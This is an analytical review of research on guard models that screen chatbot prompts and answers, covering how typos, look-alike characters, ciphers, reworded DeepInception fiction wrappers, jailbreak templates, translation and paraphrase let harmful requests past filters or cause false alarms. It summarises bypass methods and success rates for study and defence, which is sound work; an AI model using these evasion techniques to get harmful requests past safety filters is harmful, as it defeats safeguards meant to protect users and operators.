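Llama Guard 3 8B missed 6%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 13% of the prompts under the five typo variants. Different typos got different prompts through, so an attacker who could try all five on each prompt would get 20% of the prompts past the filter, which is the "best typo" figure.

How far they add up depends on how much they overlap. If the same prompts slipped through every time, the combined rate would equal the highest single rate, 13%. If no prompt slipped through twice, it would be the sum, 47%. If the misses were independent, it would be

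1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)…(1 − *m*ₖ),

where each *m* is the miss rate for one variant, and this comes to 39%. The observed 20% is much closer to the lower end. Some requests were evidently weak spots for the filter however the typist misspelled them, while most were safe from all five.

Even a filter with a low miss rate will almost certainly miss at least one variant of a prompt if it is given enough of them. The researchers also inserted each harmful prompt into 84 jailbreak templates from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B missed only 5% of these combinations, but each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one template. This is about what one would expect, because 84 independent tries with a 5% chance each succeed at least once 99% of the time.

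A company should choose the figure that fits the kind of user it is worried about. Someone who misspells a request by accident makes only one attempt, so the range of 6% to 13% applies. A determined attacker who can see whether a prompt was blocked can try many variants, so 20% is closer. That rate would rise with more variants, so a best-of-five rate in one study is not comparable with a best-of-twenty rate in another.

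The researchers calculated best-of-several rates only for the harmful prompts. The same calculation for the safe prompts, counting a false alarm if the filter blocked any variant, would also have given higher rates than those for single variants.

### What the safe prompts reveal

Granite Guardian looks almost immune to odd spelling only if the results on safe prompts are ignored. These are the results for one disguise, look-alike characters.

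| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 99% | 92% | 7 points |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 21% | 69 points |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 93% | 43% | 50 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 3% | 56 points |

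A zero in the last column means the filter's verdict doesn't depend on what the prompt asks for. The four Granite Guardian models scored close to zero because they reacted to the strange spelling and blocked nearly every prompt in this disguise, harmful or not. ShieldGemma 9B missed 41% of the disguised harmful prompts and looks far worse in an ordinary robustness test, but it was much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

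Bassani and Sanchez concede that few people would disguise a harmless request. However, people who type in a hurry or in a second language make a lot of typos. Granite Guardian 3 2B blocked between 40% and 62% of the safe prompts with typos, depending on the type of typo, and three related models blocked between 7% and 27%. None of the other eleven models blocked more than 3%. The test was harsh, since it put a mistake in every keyword. The researchers suggest cleaning up the input before it reaches the filter, which could reduce both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

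The ciphers follow the same pattern. Only Granite Guardian 3 2B, Llama Guard 3 1B and Nvidia's stricter version of Llama Guard blocked at least some of the harmful prompts in every cipher, but in two of the three ciphers they also blocked 94% to 100% of the safe prompts.

The researchers' control included no veiled versions of the safe prompts, so nobody knows how many of those Granite Guardian would have blocked. It missed only 3% to 9% of the veiled harmful requests, and the researchers suggest that better training may be the reason. That may be right, but its results for typos and disguises give good reason to suspect that it tended to block indirect language too, whether or not the request was harmful.

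### An old attack in new words

Published attacks raise similar doubts. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, and Bassani and Sanchez tried it in five fictional settings. The four Granite Guardian models caught 98% to 100% of the harmful requests. But in every setting, three of the models also blocked at least 92% of the safe requests wrapped the same way, and the fourth blocked nearly all of them in three settings.

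The researchers then reworded the wrapping but kept the logic of the attack. Granite Guardian 3 2B, which had missed no harmful requests before, now missed between 55% and 98% of them, depending on the setting. The other three missed between 8% and 52%.

These models had probably seen the attack, or close relatives of it, during training and memorized what it looks like. Both findings fit this explanation, because a filter that recognizes the wrapping will block whatever is inside it, and will stop blocking it when the wrapping looks different.

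Bassani and Sanchez draw the same conclusion about ShieldGemma, whose miss rate rose from between 21% and 32% to between 73% and 86%. The evidence is weaker here because ShieldGemma had blocked none of the safe requests in the original wrapping, so it can't have been reacting to the wrapping alone. The new wrapping may also be a stronger attack. It was more effective against all 15 models, and Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from at most 15% to at least 50%. The researchers report no results for safe requests in the new wrapping, so it is hard to say how much of the increase comes from memorization and how much from a stronger attack.

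MD-Judge, a guard model from academic researchers, missed 3% of the plain harmful prompts but none when they were placed inside the 84 jailbreak templates. It also blocked 89% of the safe requests in the same templates. Those blocks may be defensible, because many templates are themselves attempts to switch off a model's restraints. But a perfect score on known templates is poor evidence that a filter can distinguish harmful requests from safe ones or will work on new templates.

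The study also covers attacks that a search program optimizes against a particular filter. Adding a single token got harmful prompts through 44.5% of the time on average.

### Limits of the study

With 100 prompts, a miss rate of 32% is compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 42%, and a miss rate of 1% with a true rate up to about 5%. The fall in Llama Guard 3 8B's performance on veiled requests is therefore far too large to be chance, but the differences between kinds of typo may well be due to chance. The plain prompts had been public since 2023. If some developers trained on them, their models' scores on those prompts are too good, and the drop partly reflects a change from familiar to unfamiliar text.

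Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating the good results as proof of robustness, because subtler harmful requests would probably get through more often. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and hardware limits kept nearly all of them below 10 billion parameters. They tested no commercial filters, used only English prompts, and didn't check whether a protected model would have answered the prompts that got through.

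### Filters in other languages

Translation, another kind of mutation, needs the same control, because a filter that blocks everything in a foreign language can seem good at detecting harmful text in that language.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard models, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful training examples. The model learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

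The developers then translated both harmful and harmless examples, which only partly solved the problem. In their own test, the smaller of the two released models blocked 22.1% of safe prompts in English and about the same share in Arabic-script and East Asian languages. But it blocked 68.5% in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. It missed less than 9% of harmful prompts in every group, so a test using only harmful prompts would not have revealed the problem.

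The report gives limited training data as the cause and states that these two groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. Its own breakdown contradicts that statement, so the cause is still unclear. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the South Asian data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the East Asian data, where the model did much better.

African languages have had even less attention. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models in ten of them. The researchers started from risky questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written. GPT-5 turned each question into a short set of rules for a chatbot, and other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot either followed or broke the rules. The guard models had to judge whether the chatbot had followed them. The researchers ran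 the test in English, then with the conversations in a local language, then with the rules in that language as well.

Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.50 in English and 0.38 when everything was in the local language. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Both filters apply fixed categories of harm instead of the rules in the test, which helps explain their low scores even in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever rules the operator supplies, and the score of its 20-billion-parameter version fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

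The language of the rules alone made a big difference. On local-language conversations, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.81 with English rules but 0.52 with translated ones. Qwen3Guard instead improved from 0.30 to 0.42 when the rules were translated, so there is no general advice for operators on which language to use. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports a related problem from work on chatbots for refugees, where filters gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was in English or Farsi.

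Some of the drop in the African languages may come from the translations, which Abdullahi and colleagues made with Google Translate. One native speaker checked 20 samples in each of four languages. The researchers used these checks to set a minimum score on an automatic quality measure, then relied on that measure for the rest.

More recent results are mixed. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) tested filters that supervise AI agents and found that recall fell by only about one percentage point outside English, averaged over five small guard models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was not affected in any group of languages. But averages can hide many changed verdicts, because new misses and new catches cancel out. One small Nemotron model from Nvidia changed its verdict on 11.1% of items in Amharic and 10.8% in Swahili. *AfriGuard* (October 2026) still finds that filters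 do better on English than on African languages.

Translated tests also have the weakness of mostly carrying over English-speaking ideas of what is harmful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation in *BabelSafe*. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and generated prompts directly in 13 language settings, with a matched safe prompt for each basic harmful one. They also rewrote harmful prompts as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, which is close to what Bassani and Sanchez had to do by hand. They kept an item only if at least four of five large models agreed on its label. Human annotators agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time on average, so small differences between filters on this test don't mean much.

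### Newer filters and altered spelling

The closest thing to a retest of the 2025 study is in Russian. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their company's small guard model with 34 others. They applied eight mutations, such as random capitals, inserted symbols and an informal rewrite, to 345 harmful prompts and about 450 safe ones on the same subjects.

| Model | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, altered | Safe blocked, plain | Safe blocked, altered |
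|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Llama Guard 4 missed 16% of the altered harmful prompts, compared with 38% of the unaltered ones, partly because it blocked more of everything, as Granite Guardian did. Its false alarms rose from 7% to 24%. But it could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas Granite Guardian lost that ability with look-alike characters. The first three models in the table roughly doubled their miss rates and raised few extra false alarms. They are still vulnerable to odd spelling, but much less so than most of the models that Bassani and Sanchez tested. The comparison isn't exact because the language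 and prompts differ.

The increases in false alarms are probably somewhat overstated. The plain column includes almost 3,800 safe prompts that the researchers never altered, and these seem to have been easier. HiveTraceGuard-Pro blocked 1.6% of all the plain safe prompts, but 5.3% of those the researchers later altered. Its results also look better than they should, because the company wrote the test and used it while developing the model.

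The company's account of its training still shows why this weakness is hard to remove. Oblakov and colleagues added more altered examples in six rounds and changed the training method once. Repeatedly, when the model caught more altered harmful prompts, it also blocked more altered safe ones, and when it blocked fewer safe ones, it caught fewer harmful ones. They used a very small model throughout, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off.

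The model could also fail when prompts differed only slightly from its training examples. One mutation replaces each letter with the one that shares its key on another keyboard layout. An early version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful prompts in this form because its training examples used different substitutions for a few letters. After the researchers made the training substitutions match those in the test and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%.

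Altered spelling had little effect on the F1 of one new filter, a detector of harmful Chinese dialogue presented in *Calling the Bluff* (2026). In a test on 500 examples, replacing half of the content words with their spelling in Latin letters lowered F1 by about 0.001, and mixing in English lowered it by 0.004. However, the developers tested their own model, and F1 can stay nearly the same when misses and false alarms change in opposite directions.

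Typos also affect probes, a newer kind of filter. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, rather than the text itself. Probes are attractive because they need very little compute. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors cut one probe's recall by 12 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though the language model still understood users equally well. The paper's best fix recovered 95% of the lost recall.

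HiveTraceGuard-Pro did worst on the informal rewrite, a mutation that has little to do with spelling. It missed 30.7% of harmful prompts rewritten this way, compared with 4.1% of unaltered ones and at most 13.6% after any other mutation. Its developers had left the informal rewrite and two other mutations out of the training data. Those two only changed letter case, and the model missed at most 7% of harmful prompts after either one.

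## Six guard models and paraphrased answers

The informal rewrites that HiveTraceGuard-Pro so often missed changed the words of a request rather than their spelling. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, studied that kind of change in six guard models: two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They reworded a language model's answers, not users' prompts, so their results apply to filters that check a model's output and don't show how easily a user could get a reworded request past a filter. Rewording matters for answers even without an attack, because a chatbot can say the same thing in many ways.

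### Earlier tests with meaning-preserving edits

Before guard models existed, researchers were already testing whether a classifier gives the same answer when a text is edited without changing its meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) called this an invariance test and made it part of CheckList, a method for testing language software. The idea came from software engineering, where programmers who don't know a program's correct output can still check that related inputs give related outputs. One test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, a change that shouldn't affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment analyzer failed it 21% of the time.

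*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test texts, built by hand, mostly from templates. They include hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Five trained annotators labeled each text, with almost perfect agreement. Perspective API caught 99% of the hateful questions, but it was right about only 4% of the harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die. It evidently reacted more to the words than to the meaning of the sentence.

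*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) automated the search for edits with a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier's output changes. The program cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86% to 11.5% on short movie reviews.

Many of those edits changed the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits made by this program and a similar one preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). When the researchers tightened the first program's rules to preserve meaning and grammar better, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) and Chiang's *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really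 Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also found that common substitution methods often fail to keep the meaning. Much of the apparent fragility of these classifiers came from bad edits, so the reliability of any count of changed verdicts depends on how well the rewordings were checked for changes in meaning.

### From one answer to many versions

In *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, a workshop paper at the 2025 ICML machine learning conference, Pinneri and Louizos first used paraphrases to show that guard models score equivalent answers differently. The longer study, from November 2025, adds a remedy.

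The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. The same model then wrote paraphrases of each answer and judged whether each one kept the meaning. The researchers dropped the paraphrases it rejected. Each guard model scored every remaining text from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be safe, and the filter blocks texts that score below 0.5.

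In the paper's opening example, a guard model scores the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41. The second differs slightly in meaning because it implies that the request was unsafe, but both are harmless refusals, so blocking it is a mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why refusal wording matters so much. In two training collections for guard models, refusals of harmful prompts almost always carry a harmless label.

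The example is also extreme. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of refusals by hand and scored them after many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score of about 0.96 or higher, but for most of them, the score after at least one prompt differed from the original refusal's score by more than 0.9. Guard models of this kind read both the user's prompt and the answer but are instructed to judge only the answer. A refusal should be safe after any prompt, so part of the instability seems to come from the prompt rather than the rewording.

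### Counting label flips

The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the filter's verdict. Like the best-of-several miss rates in the study by Bassani and Sanchez, it grows with the number of attempts. If each paraphrase has a 2% chance of changing the verdict, and the chances are independent, then ten paraphrases produce a flip for

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

of texts, and fifty produce one for 64%. The actual growth is slower, because flips overlap, as the misses did in that study. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many paraphrases they kept per answer, so readers can't work back from a flip rate to the chance that a single rewording changes the verdict.

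The researchers sorted the original answers into three bins by score and calculated the flip rate for each.

| Model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
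| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are expected, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe bin seem much more serious, and Llama Guard 3 8B passed at least one paraphrase for half of the answers there.

But the unsafe bin probably contains very few answers. The paper doesn't give its size, but the percentages can be used to estimate it. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's rate of 60.00% fits 3 flips out of 5. The appendix gives a rate of 59.09% for all the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5, and the smallest numbers that produce it are 13 out of 22. Multiples of these counts would give the same percentages, so the bins could be larger. If there were only five answers, a rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The confidently safe bin must be far bigger, because a rate of 0.06%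 requires at least 1,500 answers, even with only one flip.

Selection alone can also produce a high flip rate among blocked answers. Suppose a filter checks 2,000 harmless answers and wrongly blocks 1% of all wordings at random. It blocks about 20 of the originals, and nearly all their paraphrases pass, so the flip rate in this group is close to 100%. Among the 1,980 answers that passed, ten paraphrases each would give a flip rate of only about 10%. The filter has the same error rate in both groups, but the blocked group contains only answers whose original wording was wrongly blocked. Real blocked answers include harmful ones too, so the effect would be weaker. But nobody labeled the answers in this study, and some flips from unsafe to safe may have corrected false alarms.

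### Whether the paraphrases kept their meaning

The flip rates also depend on Qwen's judgment of its own paraphrases. To check that judgment, Pinneri and Louizos gave Qwen 1,379 sentence pairs from a public benchmark in which people had rated similarity from 0 to 5. They treated pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent. Qwen accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 met that threshold, a precision of 64%.

The paper's main text reports a precision above 90%. With the same definition of equivalence, Qwen exceeded 90% only when the researchers excluded acceptances to which it gave a probability below 98%. It then found 22 of the 338 equivalent pairs. The appendix mentions a 95% cutoff as an option, which gives a precision of 83%, but doesn't make clear which cutoff the researchers used to build their paraphrase sets.

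The judge's precision may have been higher on the actual paraphrases than on the benchmark, because precision depends on the share of pairs that are equivalent. Only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent, whereas most sentences that a model writes as paraphrases probably are. If 80% of them are, and the judge's error rates are the same as on the benchmark, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepts would be equivalent to the original.

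Even so, the label flip rate magnifies the effect of the few unsound paraphrases, because one paraphrase is enough to count as a flip. With ten accepted paraphrases per answer and 4% of them unsound, about a third of the sets would contain at least one that changed the meaning. The true share may well be higher than 4%, since the same misreading of a sentence can lead a model to write a wrong paraphrase and then approve it. Checks done on other data also call for caution, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models judging whether answers were harmful became much less reliable when the answers came from attacks or from models other than those used to validate the judges.

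Some of the paraphrases printed in the paper are doubtful. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase allows entry with permission and reads like routine security advice. Another turns a demand to shut people with mental disabilities away from society into a question about whether to do so, and the score rises from 0.26 to 0.94. A third turns a stiff legal sentence saying that some people must return to their "respective national jurisdictions" into a blunt statement that they should go back to their own country, and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. The content is nearly the same, but hostility depends partly on tone, so a hate speech filter has some reason to score them differently.

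Other researchers have controlled the rewording more tightly. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues generate paraphrases using linguistic rules based on how users actually write, then check their quality. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested guard models that included two from the Qualcomm study. They took 100 answers to requests from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each answer three times, as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report, and as a story. A person who hadn't seen the original labels then labeled the new versions, and the new labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time.

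Llama Guard 3 8B missed 4% of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and between 2% and 4% after rewriting, so at most four verdicts can have changed in any one style. That is far fewer than a flip rate of 50% would suggest, but the two results are compatible because Eiras and colleagues used more blatant answers and only one version per style. Llama Guard 3's false alarms did rise in the story style, from 12% to 18%. In the same style, the miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma 9B and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, another open guard model.

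### Training a filter to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score. The method adjusts a small set of added weights and needs no human labels. It has three steps:

1. The guard model scores every version of an answer.
2. A rule combines the scores into one target, *t*.
3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target, which is (|*p*₁ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) ÷ *n* for scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ.

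The formula does not refer to harm, and a model could bring the distance to zero by giving every text the same score. How the rule picks the target therefore matters a lot.

Training the filter towards the average score can teach it to pass an answer even when it blocks most of the versions. Suppose that five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The filter blocks the lowest three, but the average is 0.53, so training would teach it to pass all five. The flip rates suggest why such errors lean towards "safe". The filter often scored versions of blocked answers as safe but rarely blocked versions of passed answers, so averaging raises low scores much more than it lowers high ones.

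After training on averages, some models no longer rated any answer as unsafe with high confidence. Their verdicts flipped less often, but their accuracy fell by about 1% on BeaverTails, a separate collection of answers with human safety labels. Training on the median worked little better.

The researchers' own rule, which they call skew-aware, looks at the shape of the scores. It first converts each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 1. It then measures how lopsided the scores are from their quartiles *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃:

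skew = (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) ÷ (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

If most scores are low and a few are much higher, the skew is positive and the target is low, for instance at the 25th percentile. If most are high and a few are much lower, the target is around the 75th percentile. For balanced scores, it is around the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe". The five scores above have a positive skew, so the target is 0.30 and training teaches the filter to block all five versions.

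The rule follows the main cluster of scores, which is sensible if the guard model is usually right. When it isn't, training can spread the mistake. For example, a guard model that passes most versions of a hateful answer and blocks one is trained to pass them all.

### Gains and losses

Pinneri and Louizos report that training cut variability across paraphrases by about 58% on average. That figure corresponds to the fall in a combined flip rate, which gives the three bins equal weight even though the confidently safe bin almost certainly holds most of the answers. For Llama Guard 3 8B before training, the combined rate is 44.5%, the average of 50%, 83% and 0.25%. (The paper's tables also disagree on some of these averages. After training, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's is 9.1% in the text, but its three bins average 5.3%.)

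The appendix more usefully splits the answers by whether the filter blocked or passed the original answer. The table shows each result before and after training with the skew-aware rule.

| Model | Flip rate, blocked answers | Flip rate, passed answers | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
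| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 |

After training, the flip rate fell among blocked answers in all six models but rose among passed answers in five. Because there are far more passed answers, the total number of flips may have gone up. For example, if Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 22 of the original answers and passed 1,500, about 13 blocked answers and 8 passed answers would have flipped before training, or 21 in total. After training, 1.6% of the passed answers flipped, which would be about 24 answers even without counting the blocked ones.

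The flip rates by bin can also improve without any change in the filter's behavior. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. This never moves a score across 0.5, so a company that uses that threshold would get the same verdicts and no gain in consistency. But when Pinneri and Louizos applied it to the untrained ShieldGemma 2B, the flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 51% to 3%. They divided by five, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.71. Many answers that had been scored as confidently safe, and that almost never flip, moved into the ambiguous bin and lowered its flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos point out that the verdicts are unchanged, but they still describe temperature scaling as a way to reduce flips within the bins.

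The gains in accuracy are better evidence that training helped, because BeaverTails has human labels. The reported average gain was about 2.5% relative to the starting accuracy, or about 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose in five models and barely changed in the sixth. ShieldGemma's accuracy remained below 50%, worse than random guessing, so greater consistency in that model is of little use.

Calibration is the match between a filter's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated filter is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 should be correct. The calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of verdicts with similar confidence and weighted by group size. The paper reports calibration improvements of up to 40%, but the largest in its tables is about 35%, for Llama Guard 3 1B. In Granite Guardian, which started out well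 calibrated, the error rose by almost half in the larger model and nearly doubled in the smaller one, so the general link that the researchers propose between consistency and calibration holds in only two of the three families.

### Pirates and lawyers

A guard model could become consistent on Qwen's usual paraphrases without learning to ignore wording in general. Pinneri and Louizos tested for this with answers rewritten in four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. The table shows the label flip rates before and after training.

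| Model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

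The researchers conclude that the gains carry over to new styles, which is true of the smaller Granite Guardian and of ShieldGemma, which improved in every bin at both sizes. But in both Llama Guard models and the larger Granite Guardian, flips among confidently safe answers became more common. The larger Granite Guardian also got worse in the ambiguous bin. Its flip rate in the unsafe bin fell from 20.00% to 16.67%, but that could mean only a change from one flip in five answers to one in six.

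An increase in flips in the safe bin matters more to most companies than a decrease in the unsafe bin, because most of what a chatbot writes is harmless and each of these flips would block an answer that the filter allowed in its original wording. The increase may have occurred because the training rule leans towards "unsafe", which may leave harmless answers closer to the threshold.

Before training, the unfamiliar styles caused far more flips among safe answers than ordinary paraphrases did. The rate rose from 0.06% with ordinary paraphrases to 18.9% with unfamiliar styles for the larger Granite Guardian, and from 0.8% to 49.4% for the smaller one. Both models also blocked nearly all safe prompts written in look-alike characters, so they may tend to block text that looks strange. For a company whose chatbot never uses styles such as pirate talk, these rates matter less than those for ordinary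 paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that their training and test paraphrases may share quirks, and they call for tests with variants written by people. The study also covers only answers to prompts about hate speech and only three families of open guard models, with no commercial service.

### Rewording with labels

Later work on user prompts shows that reducing a filter's sensitivity to wording can make it much worse at detecting harm. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi paraphrased 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, five filters, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, blocked between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. This range doesn't show how many verdicts the rewording changed, because the original prompts in both collections were chosen to look harmful.

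Punjabi's remedy sets a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases, and leaves the filter unchanged. This brought false alarms to 11–23%. But on JailbreakBench, the share of harmful prompts the filters caught fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, which would be too low for most uses.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained on rewordings with known labels instead. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions from blunt to indirect. Two large language models other than the one under test checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two human annotators confirmed this on a sample. This is a stronger check than Qwen's review of its own work.

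Karne then trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of these requests and tested it on the rest, with the threshold set to block 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The test focused on indirect requests that a particular language model would answer. The filter caught 24% of these before training and 98% after training on all three versions of the harmful requests. However, the share of harmless indirect requests it blocked also rose from 0.6% to 16%, because every indirect request in its training data was harmful. When Karne added harmless requests reworded in the same three ways to the training data, that share fell to 1.1%, and the filter still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

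Karne also tried adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a common way to reduce false alarms. In a version trained only on the original wording of the harmful requests, this cut the share caught from 42% to under 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts are indirect and touch on harmful subjects, and the filter seems to have learned to treat such phrasing as harmless. Training on a balanced set of both kinds of rewording still increased false alarms. The filter trained this way blocked 9% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words associated with harm, compared with 0.4% before training.

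## Ten guard models on published and newly written prompts

Karne showed that the right training data can make a filter much better at catching reworded requests. Training data that contains the test prompts can also raise a filter's score without making the filter better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of this in ten guard models from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and others.

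Young reports that each model judged 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 were already published and came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks (the larger by Shen and colleagues), and OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations written by people. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, most of which present a request as part of someone's research or corporate work.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the published prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts make up a tenth of the total, so they hardly affect the overall score:

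(1,300 × 0.910 + 145 × 0.338) ÷ 1,445 = 0.853.

IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that a company expecting new kinds of attack may be better off with this model, or with Llama Guard 3 1B, than with Qwen3Guard. Young suspects that contamination inflated the scores on published prompts, but concedes that the results can't prove it.

### How test prompts get into training data

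A filter's training data is contaminated if it contains test items or close copies of them. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several forms of contamination that raise scores to different degrees, including exact copies, paraphrases and online discussions of a benchmark.

Benchmark prompts do end up in filters' training data. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers compared their training data with a public benchmark before reporting results, and found that it contained 899 of the benchmark's 900 test prompts. The benchmark was attractive as training material because it was carefully labelled. The developers of the filter in *JavelinGuard* (2025) deliberately trained it on the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. That is legitimate, but a high score on those jailbreaks would then be weak evidence of how the filter handles new ones.

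Outsiders can't check whether Qwen3Guard's training data included test items. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples and explains how the company generated many of them, but doesn't name the collections it drew on. Test items could also have entered the training data earlier, when Alibaba trained the general-purpose model that it turned into a filter. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some such base models could write out complete questions and answers from general benchmarks. The paper proposes that developers publish a second score that counts every leaked item as wrong.

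Young's suspicion is therefore reasonable, and the reworded attack that got past Granite Guardian in the study by Bassani and Sanchez also supports it. But a drop in performance between two sets of prompts is evidence of contamination only if the sets are otherwise alike.

### A gap without any memory

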